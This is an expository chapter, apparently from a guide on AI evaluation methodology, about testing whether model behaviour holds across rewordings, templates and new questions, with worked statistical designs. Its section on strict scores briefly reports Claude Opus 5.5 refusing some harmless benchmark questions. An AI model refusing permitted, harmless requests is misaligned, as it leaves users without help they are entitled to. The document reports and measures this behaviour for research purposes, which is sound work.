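*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a much larger effect of content in an old model, GPT-2 small. Swapping one object phrase for another changed the model's accuracy at identifying the indirect object of a sentence by 85 points. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so this figure is a poor guide to how today's models behave.

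### A preference that depended on one line

Some results hold under many variations but disappear under one. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) tested whether models favour themselves over their competitors. They gave each model a list of positive and negative words and asked it to write one of two names, such as "GPT" or "Claude", after each word. When accessed through their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 answered in their own favour 87% to 98% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. Each of the six comparisons used 80 separate conversations.

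The researchers then repeated the GPT-4o comparisons through the API, with 240 conversations for each. The figures fell to 51% and 53%, and the preference vanished. More runs in either setting would have confirmed the result already found there, a strong preference on the website and none through the API.

The likely explanation was the system prompt, which apparently identifies the model as ChatGPT on the website but may not do so in the version that developers use. The team added one line giving the model its true name and ran eight variations, covering two models, two competitors for each and two sets of words. Self-preference returned in all four variations that measured it, at 90% to 99%. In the other four, the models also linked their own names with words such as "I" and "me".

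Telling a model it was a competitor usually reversed the preference. GPT-4o then favoured its real name in less than 1% of answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash strongly favoured Claude when told it was Claude, but showed no clear preference between Gemini and GPT when told it was GPT. Models also favoured "Kingo", an invented model they could not have read about, when the prompt gave them that name.

This is good evidence that the effect is not peculiar to one pair of names or one model, and the team found the same pattern in four more model families. It also shows that GPT-4o favours whichever model the prompt says it is, rather than favouring the name "GPT" under all conditions. The change that removed the effect was as informative as the variations that preserved it, because it pointed to the cause.

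### Why some results are steadier than others

A model that is nearly indifferent between two answers is easier to sway than one with a strong preference. Suppose the model chooses answer A with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ),

where x is the strength of its preference for A, and a new format lowers x by 1. A model that chose A 55% of the time will now choose it 31% of the time, so its usual answer changes. A model that chose A 95% of the time will still choose it 87% of the time.

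The moral dilemmas fit this pattern. Oh and Demberg selected about 1,000 scenarios for each characteristic, such as age, and compared the answers to three versions of each scenario. For Llama 3.1 70B, the three answers were not all the same in 16% of the choices between people and pets, 59% of those between old and young people, and 70% of those between men and women. Random guessing would give 75%. The model therefore had a fairly stable preference for saving people over pets, but little or none between men and women.

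Indifference doesn't explain every failure. With "Case" labels, Llama 2 7B usually answered correctly that killing nobody was better, but with letter labels its accuracy was close to chance because the new format had stopped it from doing the task. Even a strong preference can disappear if the change removes its cause, as GPT-4o's self-preference did. Evaluators can expect a large effect to survive small, incidental changes in wording, but not every change to the stimulus.

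The answer format can affect how far results move, because a model may favour a lettered option for its letter or position rather than its content. Open answers avoid this problem, and spelling mistakes barely affected their originality in the bottle task. This may also be because a request for ideas usually remains clear with several words misspelt, while a multiple-choice question may depend on one exact word. But open answers have to be scored, and scoring errors can hide real differences, as they may have done in the sycophancy study.

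Newer and larger models are steadier in some ways. In the dilemmas, Llama 3.1 70B was more consistent than the smaller models, and Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 were barely affected by the padding that lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by more than 20 points. But GPT-4 favoured the first option more than GPT-3 did, and GPT-5 lost more accuracy from paraphrasing than any open model in *Brittlebench*. Claude Opus 4.5 was more accurate when asked to reason step by step, but damaging the words in a question still lowered its accuracy by 2.4 points, compared with 2.8 without the reasoning.

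The experiments on option order and labels mostly used models from 2024 or earlier, so their exact figures are out of date. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were still sensitive to wording in late 2025, although both have since been replaced. Hoang's chess experiment provides a small example from the current generation, in which adding one definition stopped Astra from using the chess program. That definition clarified what the task allowed, so the result doesn't show whether Astra would react to a change of labels alone.

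## Designs that test for stimulus variation

An evaluator can seldom tell in advance whether a result will hold for other stimuli, so the test has to vary them. To find out whether the sentence "Check your answer before you give it" helps with everyday arithmetic in general, the evaluator of the arithmetic test has to decide which other questions and wordings count, and test with those too.

### Stating what the claim covers

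Any claim about an effect covers a range of stimuli, even if nobody states the range. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a guide to research on language models in psychology, advises researchers who have tested only one prompt to limit their claims to the form "Under this exact wording, manipulation X affects output Y." An evaluator who wants to make a broader claim about the checking sentence should state the range in advance. For example, the range could be short problems about bills, recipes or journeys, in any clear English wording that asks for a final number.

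The tested stimuli then have to represent that range. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), which examines the use of language models as substitutes for human participants, sets out two conditions for generalizing from a sample of scenarios to the collection a researcher cares about. First, the model's average error on the sample should match, in expectation, its average error on the collection, which may not hold if the sample is whatever problems came to mind first. Second, the scenarios must not have leaked into the model's training data, as problems copied from a website may have.

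### Which changes keep the construct

A variant preserves the construct if it tests the same ability at about the same difficulty. In an arithmetic test, replacing "Solve this problem" with "Work out the answer" preserves the construct. Changing a restaurant bill to a taxi fare also preserves it if the new problem has as many steps and its numbers are equally hard to work with. Giving the model a calculator does not, because the test would no longer measure the model's own arithmetic.

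Whether a prompt change preserves the construct depends on the claim being tested. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) is an audit that compares several versions of each prompt. For reasoning questions, the baseline asks for only the letter of the right option, while the version labelled as a format change tells the model to think step by step first. If the model does better with the second version, working through the problem may have helped, so the improvement doesn't show that the baseline score was an artifact. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) also includes a step-by-step prompt, but there it is a legitimate variant because the study treats its prompts as a sample of commonly used prompting strategies.

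In a tutorial on models that mark learners' writing, Kishore points out that adding a marking criterion to a paraphrase exaggerates the effect of wording, while using nearly identical paraphrases hides it. Kishore recommends fixing the criteria first and then varying features that should be irrelevant, such as the order of the descriptors or the role the prompt gives the model. Two experts should confirm that the versions are equivalent before anyone collects data.

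### Writing and checking paraphrases

A paraphrase set presents each question in several wordings. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, built such sets for two factual and two mathematical benchmarks. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and a filter removed any that shared at least 80% of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then checked that each remaining paraphrase asked for the same information as the original, and a smaller model checked that the two implied each other. People who examined about 1,250 pairs agreed that the questions were equivalent in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

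Even a small error rate matters because each set contains several paraphrases. If 4% of paraphrases are flawed, 18% of sets of five will contain at least one. GPT-4.1 gave both right and wrong answers within 15% of the sets of school mathematics problems, and flawed paraphrases may have caused some of the wrong answers. Its average accuracy fell by 4.3 points across the paraphrases, but the majority verdict in each set was only 0.4 points less accurate than the original. A few flawed paraphrases per set would produce this pattern, as would a model that sometimes fails on sound ones. The team reports that stricter checking with several judge models did not change its conclusions.

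*Humanity's First Exam*, by Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), tested 18 models on tasks that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture. It grouped prompts into families, each with an original and several variants. An audit removed 115 of the 251 families because of problems such as ambiguity, wrong reference answers or variants that changed the task.

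The team's selection method probably made such problems more common. The team kept a variant only if at least one of seven models had failed it in four attempts, and a question with a wrong reference answer easily passes that filter. The filter also makes the remaining variants harder than a random sample of rewordings. The benchmark therefore shows that models fail some simple variants, but not how often an ordinary rewording would cause a failure.

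### Crossing variants with questions and conditions

In a crossed design, every question appears in every wording under every condition. For the checking sentence, the evaluator could put 100 questions into six wordings, each with and without the sentence, for 1,200 answers. Any advantage that a wording gives to both conditions then cancels out of the comparison. If the sentence appeared in only three of the six wordings, an apparent improvement might come from the wordings themselves.

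The evaluator should also repeat part of the design. If the model fails a question in one wording and solves it in the other five, the failure could be due to chance or to an effect of that wording on that question. As the Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter on reliability explains, one answer per combination isn't enough to tell which. Asking 20 of the questions two more times in all 12 combinations would take 480 extra answers and show how much of the variation is due to chance.

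### A random wording for each question

With full crossing, six wordings take six times as many answers as one. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-level Randomization*, propose a design that needs fewer answers. They draw a new combination of task description, prompt format, option labels and worked examples for each question, rather than using one template for the whole benchmark. They then repeat the benchmark with new draws and average the scores.

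Drawing a template at random for each question works because a single template can raise or lower the score on many questions at once. With random draws, questions whose templates suit the model offset those whose templates don't. The arithmetic test has a between-question variance of 0.15, a within-question variance of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 3 points across templates. One run of 100 questions with a single template therefore has a standard error of 5.4 points. Giving each question its own template from a large pool lowers the standard error to 4.5 points with no extra answers. With a pool of only four templates, it is 4.7 points, because the score still depends on which four the evaluator wrote.

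In the team's experiments, randomization reduced the average correlation between questions from 0.46 to 0.12 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The new method needed about three runs to bring the standard deviation of an average score down to 2 points, compared with about 6.5 for the usual method. It needed fewer runs partly because it varied several features of the prompt instead of only one, which reduces the variation even without a separate draw for each question.

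Random wording suits an evaluator who wants a fair total score. It is less useful for explaining why a model failed a particular question, because each run uses only one wording of that question. An evaluator comparing two models can use the same random assignment for both, so that each question is worded identically for the two models.

### New questions and a second study

Paraphrases and random templates cannot remove a flaw in the content of the questions. If the checking sentence helps only with problems that contain an irrelevant number, the improvement will persist across faithful paraphrases because they keep that number. Only new questions without such numbers would show that the improvement depends on them.

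*Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) shows how far a change of items can move a conclusion. It studies AI agents that save shortened notes for later use. Shortening tends to remove qualifications, so that a rumor reads as fact. Kwon wrote each claim in two forms, one giving its source and certainty in labelled fields and the other giving them in brackets. A model compressed both, and a blind reader model judged whether the stored note still presented the claim as uncertain.

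The first ten claims all came from office work. On the two tightest length limits, labelled fields kept the qualification 3.7 percentage points more often on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is consistent with no effect. In an earlier draft, Kwon concluded that the effect disappeared when claims were the unit of analysis, and that it was absent from Sonnet models. Kwon then extended the set to 60 claims from seven areas, including medicine and news. The advantage rose to 15.8 points on Haiku and 15.3 on Sonnet, and Kwon withdrew both conclusions.

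Kwon wrote fifty of those claims after seeing the first ten fail, so the choice of new material could have favored the effect. To test this, Kwon wrote 60 more and publicly committed to a prediction and a decision rule before running them on Haiku. A sign test with p of 0.05 or more would mean the effect had not replicated, and an average outside 8 to 25 points would mean the predicted size was wrong. The average was 15.6 points, with 38 claims favoring labelled fields and one favoring brackets.

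The four designs suit different doubts about a result:

| Design | What changes | Main use | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase set | The wording of each question | Finding answers that depend on phrasing | Flaws in the questions' content |
| Random wording for each question | Template, format and worked examples | Keeping one template from dominating the total | Flaws in the questions' content; the cause of a particular failure |
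| New questions, same template | The questions | Exposing traps and memorised answers | The template |
| Second study with new stimuli | Questions and, ideally, wordings, with the prediction fixed first | Checking that the researcher did not tune the stimuli to the result | Flaws that both sets share |

### Analysing the results stimulus by stimulus

The analysis should treat questions and wordings as random factors if the claim extends beyond those in the test. For the checking sentence, a suitable model of the log-odds of a correct answer to question i in wording j is

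log-odds = a + qᵢ + wⱼ + s × (b + uᵢ + vⱼ),

where s is 1 if the prompt contains the sentence and 0 if it doesn't. The terms qᵢ and wⱼ are random baselines for questions and wordings. The average effect of the sentence is b, while uᵢ and vⱼ let that effect differ between questions and between wordings. Leaving out these last two terms, known as random slopes, can make the interval for b too narrow. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) gives sample code with baselines only and advises adding slopes where the effect may vary.

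Small samples make such models hard to fit. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), software from the UK AI Security Institute, uses Bayesian models that also work with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. They rely on partial pooling, which moves the estimate for each stimulus towards the overall average, and furthest where there is least data. With the arithmetic variances above, a question that the AI model got wrong in its only attempt would have an estimated success rate of roughly 18%, rather than 0%. After five failures, the estimate would be below 5%. Pooling makes better use of the available data, but it can't show how the AI model would respond to a kind of wording that the evaluation left out.

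A plot with one bar per stimulus is easier to check than a statistical model. On Haiku, labelled fields did better on 37 of Kwon's first 60 claims, worse on 2, and tied on 21, so a few unusual claims can't explain the average. The individual results also pointed to a weakness in using a single field for the source, which had no room for two conflicting accounts. Across both models, three of the six claims on which labelled fields did worst had sources that disagreed.

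### A worked plan with simulated ratings

Generalizability theory, which educational researchers developed for tests and examiners, turns these ideas into a plan. A first study estimates how much variance comes from each factor, and a calculation then predicts how reliable other designs would be. Kishore's simulated ratings, in which three models mark learners' requests under four wordings of the instructions, provide an example. The components that affect how the requests rank are:

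| Source of variance | Size |
|---|---|
| Differences between requests | 1.089 |
| Wordings that rank the requests differently | 0.052 |
| Models that rank the requests differently | 0.154 |
| Particular combinations of wording and model | 0.072 |
| Repeated runs and anything unexplained | 0.108 |

With V wordings, M models and R runs of each combination, the generalizability coefficient is

1.089 / (1.089 + 0.052/V + 0.154/M + 0.072/(V × M) + 0.108/(V × M × R)).

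The first component is the signal, and the others are error. A coefficient of 1 would mean that other acceptable wordings and models would rank the requests the same way.

Agreement between runs of one configuration was about 0.93 because the quirks of the model and wording count as signal in that figure. Counting them as error lowers the coefficient to 1.089/1.475, or 0.74. More runs reduce only the variance between runs, so they can't raise the coefficient above 1.089/1.367, or 0.80.

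| Wordings × models × runs | Calls per request | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 1 × 3 × 1 | 3 | 0.87 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | 0.94 |

Two wordings, each given to two models, reach 0.88 with four calls per request. A single model would need an unlimited number of wordings to match that, because adding wordings would not remove the model's own way of ranking the requests. Increasing the calls from 12 to 60 by adding runs gains only 0.01.

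The coefficient depends on the claim as well as the design. If a school will always use these three models as its panel, it wants to measure their shared judgement, and the coefficient for the 12-call design rises from 0.93 to 0.98. If the school needs a pass mark rather than a ranking, differences in strictness between wordings and between models also matter, and the coefficient for a single configuration is only 0.67.

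These data are simulated, so a real evaluation needs its own pilot study. Messing cautions that the recommendations from a pilot depend on the prompts and judges it includes.

### How many variants are enough?

Two or three wordings can make an average more reliable, but they give little information about how much results vary across wordings. In the simulated data, the estimated variance in strictness between the four wordings was 0.053, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore recommends six to ten checked paraphrases. If the true scores for different variants follow a bell curve and each is measured precisely, four variants give a 95% interval for their standard deviation of about 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate. With ten variants, the interval narrows to about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate, and with twenty, to about 0.8 to 1.5 times. *Knowledge without Wisdom* uses three prompting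 strategies, so the same problem limits what it can show about prompting strategies in general.

Supporting the claim that an effect appears in nearly every wording requires even more variants. If a share f of all acceptable wordings lack the effect, the chance that 20 randomly drawn wordings all show it is (1 − f)²⁰, which falls to 5% when f is about 14%. An evaluator who sees the effect in all 20 can therefore say with 95% confidence only that no more than about 14% of acceptable wordings lack it.

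| Variants tested, all showing the effect | Largest share that could still lack it |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

One exception in 20 would raise the bound from 14% to about 22%. These figures hold only if the variants are drawn at random from the population the claim covers, and each variant has enough answers to tell whether it shows the effect. Twenty paraphrases that one model wrote from one request are not a random draw, so the true share of exceptions could be higher than the bound.

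### Robust on average, or to every variant

An average score can stay almost the same while many individual answers change. When Faghih and colleagues paraphrased the questions, accuracy usually moved by less than five points. For one small model, Qwen3 1.7B, the majority verdict across paraphrases of a set of trick questions was 16.9% accurate, the same as the original answers. But the verdict differed from the original answer on 23% of the questions, with gains and losses cancelling out.

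Kelly and colleagues report average accuracy alongside a much stricter measure, the chance that a model answers all four prompts in a family correctly on all four attempts at each. GPT-6.2 Astra's average accuracy was 97.8%, and its chance of answering the same prompt correctly four times was nearly the same, at 97.5%. Its chance of getting the whole family right was 92.4%. Repeating prompts therefore revealed almost nothing about Astra's failures, which occurred on particular prompts that it got wrong nearly every time. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 91.2% and got whole families right 63.0% of the time, partly because it refused some harmless questions.

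A strict score should be reported with the number of variants used. If a model has an independent 97% chance of answering each variant correctly, it will get all of four variants right 89% of the time, but all of twenty only 54% of the time. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that models kept producing new answers as the researchers added paraphrases, up to the maximum of five. A model that passes every variant in a small set could therefore still fail on others.

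The average is usually the better guide for someone choosing a model to answer many unrelated questions. Strict scores matter more when a single failure would be serious or when users will phrase the same request in many ways. The same distinction applies to experimental effects, since the checking sentence could raise scores by 6 points on average and still lower them for some wordings.

### Variants that share a flaw

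Results can agree across variants because the variants share a flaw. Kwon concedes that the replication's new claims had the same author as the original ones, were in English, and followed an existing specification. Fixing the prediction in advance ruled out choosing claims after seeing which ones worked, but both sets could still share a writing habit that happens to favor labelled fields. Variants written by a model can also share a flaw. Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini both to write and to check paraphrases, so it could have missed the same shift in meaning both times, although the second model and the human checks reduce that risk.

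Having several people write the questions helps, particularly if the analysis compares results between writers. Three people could each write 30 arithmetic questions from the same description without seeing one another's work. If the checking sentence helps only with one person's questions, the evaluator should look for what is peculiar to those questions. Questions from real users would be better still, because nobody wrote them for the experiment.

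Even agreement across authors, wordings and models would not show that a test measures the right thing. In Kishore's simulation, the models' ratings rose relative to human ratings by 0.23 points, on a scale from 0 to 5, for each standard deviation of request length. Every model and wording had this bias, so the analysis counted it as a real difference between requests. The combined ratings had a coefficient of 0.93 and a correlation of 0.88 with the human average. Neither figure revealed the bias, which appeared only when the tutorial compared the gap between model and human ratings with request length.

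Evaluators therefore have to test directly for the biases they suspect. They can also measure the same ability in more than one format. The Stanford AIMS Lab recommends at least two, such as multiple-choice and open answers. If a model's reasoning score in one format predicts its knowledge score in that format better than it predicts its reasoning score in the other, the format is probably affecting the results more than the ability is.

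### Interpreting a failed variant

If the checking sentence improves scores in nine wordings but makes no difference in the tenth, the effect may depend on the wording, or the tenth wording may have changed what the test measures. The evaluator needs to rule out chance and scoring errors before choosing between these explanations.

Repeated runs are the right way to check whether an improvement is missing from one wording only by chance. If the true improvement on 100 questions is 6 points in every wording, and the within-question variance is 0.05, there is about a one in four chance that at least one wording will show no improvement when each is run once. With five runs of each, this would almost never happen.

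A scoring error can look like a failure by the model. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) notes that simple scoring rules often fail when a model's answer departs from the expected format, and uses a judge model to compare meanings instead. If the tenth wording led the model to write "twelve dollars" and the scoring program looked only for digits, the scoring error would be visible in the raw replies.

Human participants can help test whether the variant still measures the same construct. The evaluator can give some of them the original and others the variant, without saying which one the model failed. If they also do worse on the variant, the variant is harder or less clear. If they find the two equally easy, the effect is more likely to be fragile. Simple control questions also help. In Oh and Demberg's experiment, clear-cut moral choices showed that Llama 2 7B had stopped doing the task.

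Comparing models gives a further but ambiguous clue to the cause of failures. In one of Kelly and colleagues' spatial reasoning families, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, in 78 of 108 attempts. The other three prompts produced only 11 failures in 324 attempts. This difference suggests that something about the variant caused the failures. It could be an ambiguity that the team's audit missed or a feature that today's models all handle badly. The human test can't show which, because it covered only the original prompt in each family.

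If the variant seems sound, the evaluator can next find out which feature matters. Perhaps only the tenth wording puts the request for a final number before the problem. The evaluator can write several new wordings with that order and several without it. If the checking sentence fails only in the first group, the claim should exclude prompts with that order. If it works in both, something else about the tenth wording was responsible.

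The evaluator should set the rules for excluding a variant before seeing any results, and the people who judge whether variants are equivalent shouldn't know which ones failed. Otherwise they can easily find fault with a variant whose results contradict the claim and overlook the same fault in one whose results support it.
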